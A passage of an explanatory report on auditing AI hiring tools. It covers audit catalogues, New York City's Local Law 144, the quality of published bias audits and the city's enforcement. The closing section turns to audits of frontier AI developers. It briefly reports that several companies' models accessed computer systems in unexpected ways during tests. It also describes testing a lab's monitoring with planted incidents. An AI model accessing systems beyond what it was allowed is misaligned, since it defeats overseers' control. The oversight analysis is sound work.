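| To the model | Which features change a score, and whether an update changed decisions | Who applies, which cut-off the employer uses and what recruiters do with the scores |
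| To internal records | Real selection rates, who knew about a problem and when | Anything nobody recorded, and whether the records are true |

It is easier to prove from outside that a fault exists than that it doesn't. If an outsider sends the tool 500 pairs of CVs and the two CVs in each pair always get the same answer, the tool probably treats fewer than 0.6 per cent of such pairs differently. This estimate applies only to the kinds of CV the outsider thought to send.

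An auditor with a copy of the model can run thousands of CVs through it, each with and without a career break. The vendor could supply a different version from the one its clients use, so the auditor should resubmit some CVs from the employer's log and check whether the scores match those in the log. This check requires access to both the model and the employer's records.

According to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), most employers in New York that use hiring tools lease them, and typically neither the employer nor its auditor has direct access to the vendor's training data or the inner workings of its software. An auditor without this access may be able to show that a gap exists but can't trace it to its source.

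### Two catalogues for auditors

Auditors can draw their requirements from an existing catalogue, such as the *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS. It covers six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. For each dimension, an assessor works out how much protection the use requires, analyses the risks, sets objectives, chooses criteria for meeting them and examines the measures taken. The assessor then judges each area of risk as a whole, summarises the dimension and finally considers all the dimensions together.

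For the CV tool, one risk is that career breaks lower women's scores. The objective might be that a break makes no difference unless it matters for the job. The criterion might then be that removing the break from a CV changes the decision in at most 2 per cent of cases. The catalogue groups measures by whether they concern the data, the AI component, its embedding or its operation. The vendor could add CVs with career breaks to the training data and retest the model, and the employer could have recruiters review such CVs and repeat the test every month. The assessor would have to argue that these measures together reduce the risk enough.

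This resembles an assurance case, but with a fixed list of risk areas. The criteria can still vary with the use. Poretschkin and colleagues point out that software that analyses job applications needs a different assessment from software that inspects car bodies. The drawback is that two assessors may choose different criteria and reach different verdicts.

The testing company TÜV AUSTRIA relies more on statistics. Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems*, describe a catalogue that it has developed since 2019 and used to audit several systems in production. The core of the method has three requirements:

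- A precise statistical definition of the application domain, meaning the cases the system will handle.
- Minimum performance levels that depend on the risk.
- A statistical test of those levels on independent samples from the domain.

The domain has to be precise because a system's average performance depends on which cases it gets. Suppose the CV tool makes mistakes on 5 per cent of sales applications and 20 per cent of warehouse applications. If 80 per cent of an employer's applications are for sales jobs and the rest are for warehouse jobs, the tool's error rate is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 20 = 8 per cent. If only 40 per cent of another employer's applications are for sales jobs, the rate is 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 20 = 14 per cent. The same software would be within a 10 per cent limit at the first employer but exceed it at the second.

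Sample size also matters. Suppose an auditor of another tool finds 20 wrong rejections among 300 random files, or 6.7 per cent. If the true rate were 10 per cent, 20 or fewer mistakes would turn up only about 3 per cent of the time, so the tool very probably meets the limit. Seven mistakes among 100 files is a similar rate but weaker evidence, because a tool with a true rate of 10 per cent would do at least that well about 21 per cent of the time.

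The samples must also be independent of the tool's development. In their audits, Schweighofer and colleagues found data leakage, in which information from the test cases was used in training. The tool can then do well on the test without being able to judge new applicants. They also found poorly defined domains, neglected biases and a lack of controls for drift.

A statistical test gives a clearer result than an assessor's overall argument, but only for measurable properties. It would not show whether a rejected applicant has a fair chance to appeal. TÜV AUSTRIA therefore also examines software security, ethics, data privacy, the development team's competence and the monitoring arrangements. An auditor could use the Fraunhofer procedure to decide which risks matter and TÜV AUSTRIA's tests to assess those that can be measured.

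### An ethics-based audit at AstraZeneca

Both catalogues concentrate on one system at a time, but a large company may use hundreds. In a case study published in 2022, Jakob Mökander and Luciano Floridi observed one such company, the pharmaceutical company AstraZeneca, for 12 months as it prepared for and underwent an ethics-based audit of its use of AI. They define ethics-based auditing as a structured process for assessing whether an organisation's past or present behaviour is consistent with moral principles or norms.

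Mökander and Floridi found that the main difficulties in a large company's ethics-based audit were familiar problems of corporate governance, whereas much earlier research had concentrated on finding the right metrics. The company had to apply common standards across a decentralised organisation, decide what the audit should cover, and communicate and manage the changes internally. It also had difficulty measuring outcomes. The case shows that a large company can go through such an audit, but it is weak evidence that patients or employees are better off as a result.

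### What New York City requires

Local Law 144 goes further by making one indicator compulsory. An employer in New York City may use an automated employment decision tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The auditor must calculate impact ratios, which compare each group's selection rate with the highest group's rate, by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The employer must publish a summary of the audit on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1,500 per violation per day.

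Local Law 144 sets no minimum for the ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.40 and keep using the tool without breaching the law, although other discrimination laws would still apply. Publishing the results is meant to help applicants avoid employers with bad ones and to push employers and vendors to improve their tools for fear of embarrassment.

The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. An employer that ranks applicants mainly by a CV tool's score would therefore need an audit, while one that used the same tool but gave the score and the interview equal weight would not. An outsider cannot check how much weight recruiters really give the score.

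### What the published audits contain

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published under the law between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, and found audits for only about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies. The city keeps no central collection of audits, and some employers or auditors had replaced an old report with a new one at the same web address.

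Wright and colleagues collected 13 different reports containing 386 impact ratios, and 96 per cent of the ratios were above the four-fifths threshold of 0.80. Gerchick and colleagues found that 53 per cent of the audits in their larger collection had at least one ratio below 0.80. The two figures are compatible because an audit contains many ratios. If a report has 30 ratios, and each has an independent 4 per cent chance of being below 0.80, the chance that at least one is below is 1 − 0.96³⁰, or about 71 per cent. All the low ratios that Gerchick and colleagues found involved race, either alone or combined with sex.

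Several features of the law and of the audits make even accurate ratios hard to interpret.

For tools that score candidates, the law defines the rate as the share of a group that scores above the median, but employers may use a much higher cut-off. Suppose 520 of 1,000 men and 480 of 1,000 women score above the median on the CV tool. The published ratio would be 0.48 ÷ 0.52 = 0.92. If 300 of the men and 210 of the women pass the employer's higher cut-off, the ratio that matters to applicants is 0.21 ÷ 0.30 = 0.70.

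**Pooled data.** An auditor may combine data from several employers that use the same tool. If the employer with 300 and 210 passes contributes 2,000 of 40,000 applications, and the others all pass 30 per cent of both sexes, the pooled ratio is about 0.985. The employer could publish this figure without disclosing its own ratio of 0.70. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of an employer's own data was in the audit it had posted.

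An auditor may use test data if there is too little data from real use, and auditors did so in 16 per cent of the reports. In some cases, they used a random-number function to generate scores for fictitious applicants, so the results provide no information about the tool.

In 83 per cent of audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how low each ratio could be if all these applicants belonged to the group in question. On that assumption, which they acknowledge is extreme, 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.80. Under the milder assumption that these applicants resembled the others in sex and race, the figure was still 28 per cent.

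Auditors did not apply the formula consistently. No impact ratio should be above 1, but 54 per cent of the audits had at least one that was, mostly because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the standard of comparison. The law also lets auditors leave out the ratio for groups that make up less than 2 per cent of the data, so audits often gave no ratio for Native American and Pacific Islander applicants.

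### What a missing report means

Most employers published nothing. About five months after the law took effect, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, and the researchers then asked employers to correct any errors, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*. Even among the 267 employers that had open jobs in the city at the time, the students found reports for only about 5 per cent (14) and notices for about 4 per cent (12).

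It would be easy to conclude that about 95 per cent of employers broke the law, but Wright and colleagues list several possible reasons for a missing report or notice, and only some of them involve a breach:

| Possible reason | Would it be a breach? |
|---|---|
| The employer uses no such tool | No |
| It uses one but does not know about the law | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
| It has decided that the law does not cover its tool | Only if the decision is wrong |
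| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using the tool |
| It has an audit but keeps it private to reduce legal risk | Yes |
| It sends notices by email or post | No, as far as the notice is concerned |
| The report is online but hard to find | Possibly, since the law requires a clear and conspicuous place |

Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". A researcher can count the employers that visibly comply but cannot tell how many do not, because outsiders don't know which employers the law covers. Some may have stopped using these tools, since Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports that the law led some employers to avoid them.

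A missing report does not show that a system is fair. An employer whose audit finds a low impact ratio has good reason to withhold the report, because applicants or regulators could use it in a discrimination case. Wright and colleagues calculate a theoretical maximum penalty of $547,500 a year for breaking Local Law 144, but a federal case or private lawsuit can cost far more.

This also makes the tools look better in published results than they are. Suppose 100 employers use such tools and half have a ratio below 0.80. If 20 employers with good results publish them but only two with bad results do, 9 per cent of the published reports will show a problem that affects 50 per cent of employers. Nobody knows whether the real distortion is that large, but publishing more reports would not remove it as long as employers can choose whether to publish.

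### How the city enforced the law

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection is responsible for enforcing the law. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and concluded that it was ineffective.

The Comptroller's staff used many of the methods an auditor would use on a company. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the staff interviewed officials, read policies, examined complaint records and made test calls to 311, the city's general helpline. Three quarters of the test calls about hiring tools never reached the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

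The Comptroller's staff also rechecked 32 companies that had published audits and that the department had already reviewed. The department had found one problem. The staff found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. According to DLA Piper, the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The 17 violations are only potential, but the difference suggests that the department's reviews were not thorough.

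The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But most complaint calls went astray, so a lack of complaints could not show that violations were rare. The department fully accepted ten of the 13 recommendations and partly accepted one. It agreed to route and track complaints properly, monitor annual audits and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. Citing limited resources, it declined to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints. Wright and colleagues had thought the law gave the department no power to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller found that it did.

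Enforcement may now become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a research and data analysis division, and that algorithmic decision-making is one of its priorities. The firm advises employers to list their automated hiring tools. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees, which could provide evidence unavailable from impact ratios.

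Since 1 January 2026, by contrast, the Illinois Human Rights Act has required employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions and has prohibited discriminatory use (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). Disclosing a bad result is therefore not enough to comply with the law, but someone still has to find the discrimination and prove it.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Under Local Law 144, the auditor must have no financial stake in the employer or in the outcome. But the employer chooses the auditor, pays the fee and decides whether to hire the same auditor the next year. Gerchick and colleagues found both a 2023 and a 2024 report for 13 employers or vendors, almost all of which had kept the same auditor. They may simply have been satisfied with the work, but an auditor that reports bad results has reason to fear losing the client.

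One auditor in the collection stated whether tools had "passed" various standards. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit by this firm in which a tool had failed, even though some of its audits lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Readers of the published audits cannot tell whether the firm is lenient or whether clients whose tools failed kept the results to themselves.

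The market is also small. Gerchick and colleagues counted 11 auditing firms, and three of them produced more than half of the reports. One of these was DCI Consulting Group, for which Timko and Schmidt write. DCI gains business if the city enforces the law more strictly, so its staff may be biased when they advise employers to prepare for stricter enforcement. However, DLA Piper describes the Comptroller's main findings in the same way as DCI's staff.

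A regulator could reduce these conflicts of interest by assigning auditors to employers at random and paying them from a fund to which all employers contribute. It could also repeat some audits itself. If an auditing firm does 40 audits a year and gets ten badly wrong, a regulator that repeats four at random has about a 70 per cent chance of finding at least one of those ten. The firm would not know in advance which four the regulator would choose.

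Auditors also need standards for their own work. At a minimum, they should name the tool's version, state where the data came from and how much is missing, and keep their working papers so that someone else can repeat the calculations. Many New York audits fell short of this. In 86 per cent of them, Gerchick and colleagues could not find the date the employer began using the tool, although the law requires that date. In 62 per cent, they could not find the type of job. They recommend that future laws require employers to submit audits in a standard, machine-readable format to a public collection and keep old versions available.

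### Auditing the largest AI developers

Outside scrutiny of the largest AI developers has so far depended mostly on their cooperation, as when Anthropic gave METR access to transcripts.

In September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The accord is voluntary and originally had no deadlines. On 3 December, the White House published some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

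| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | To form an internal team that monitors model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | To have minimum internal standards for those controls, and to aim for an independent board committee to meet and review compliance |

According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, one purpose of the controls is to prevent models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. This is worth preventing because several companies' models have done it during tests.

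The companies have promised to hire auditors by the end of the year, but Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The minimum standards are due a month after the hiring deadline, so an auditor who starts in December may at first have no agreed standards to check against. If the companies write these standards themselves, they will decide what counts as a pass. None of the published deadlines concerns what the auditors may see or whether they will publish their findings.

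Access to internal records would matter most. With it, an auditor could test a company's monitoring by adding 50 invented but realistic incidents to its transcripts and counting how many the company finds. If the company found 48, its monitoring would probably catch between 87 and 99 per cent of similar incidents. That would be much stronger evidence than Anthropic's transcript search, which had only four known incidents to find again. The auditor would have to keep the invented incidents secret until the search was over, and vary them enough that the company couldn't recognise them by their style.
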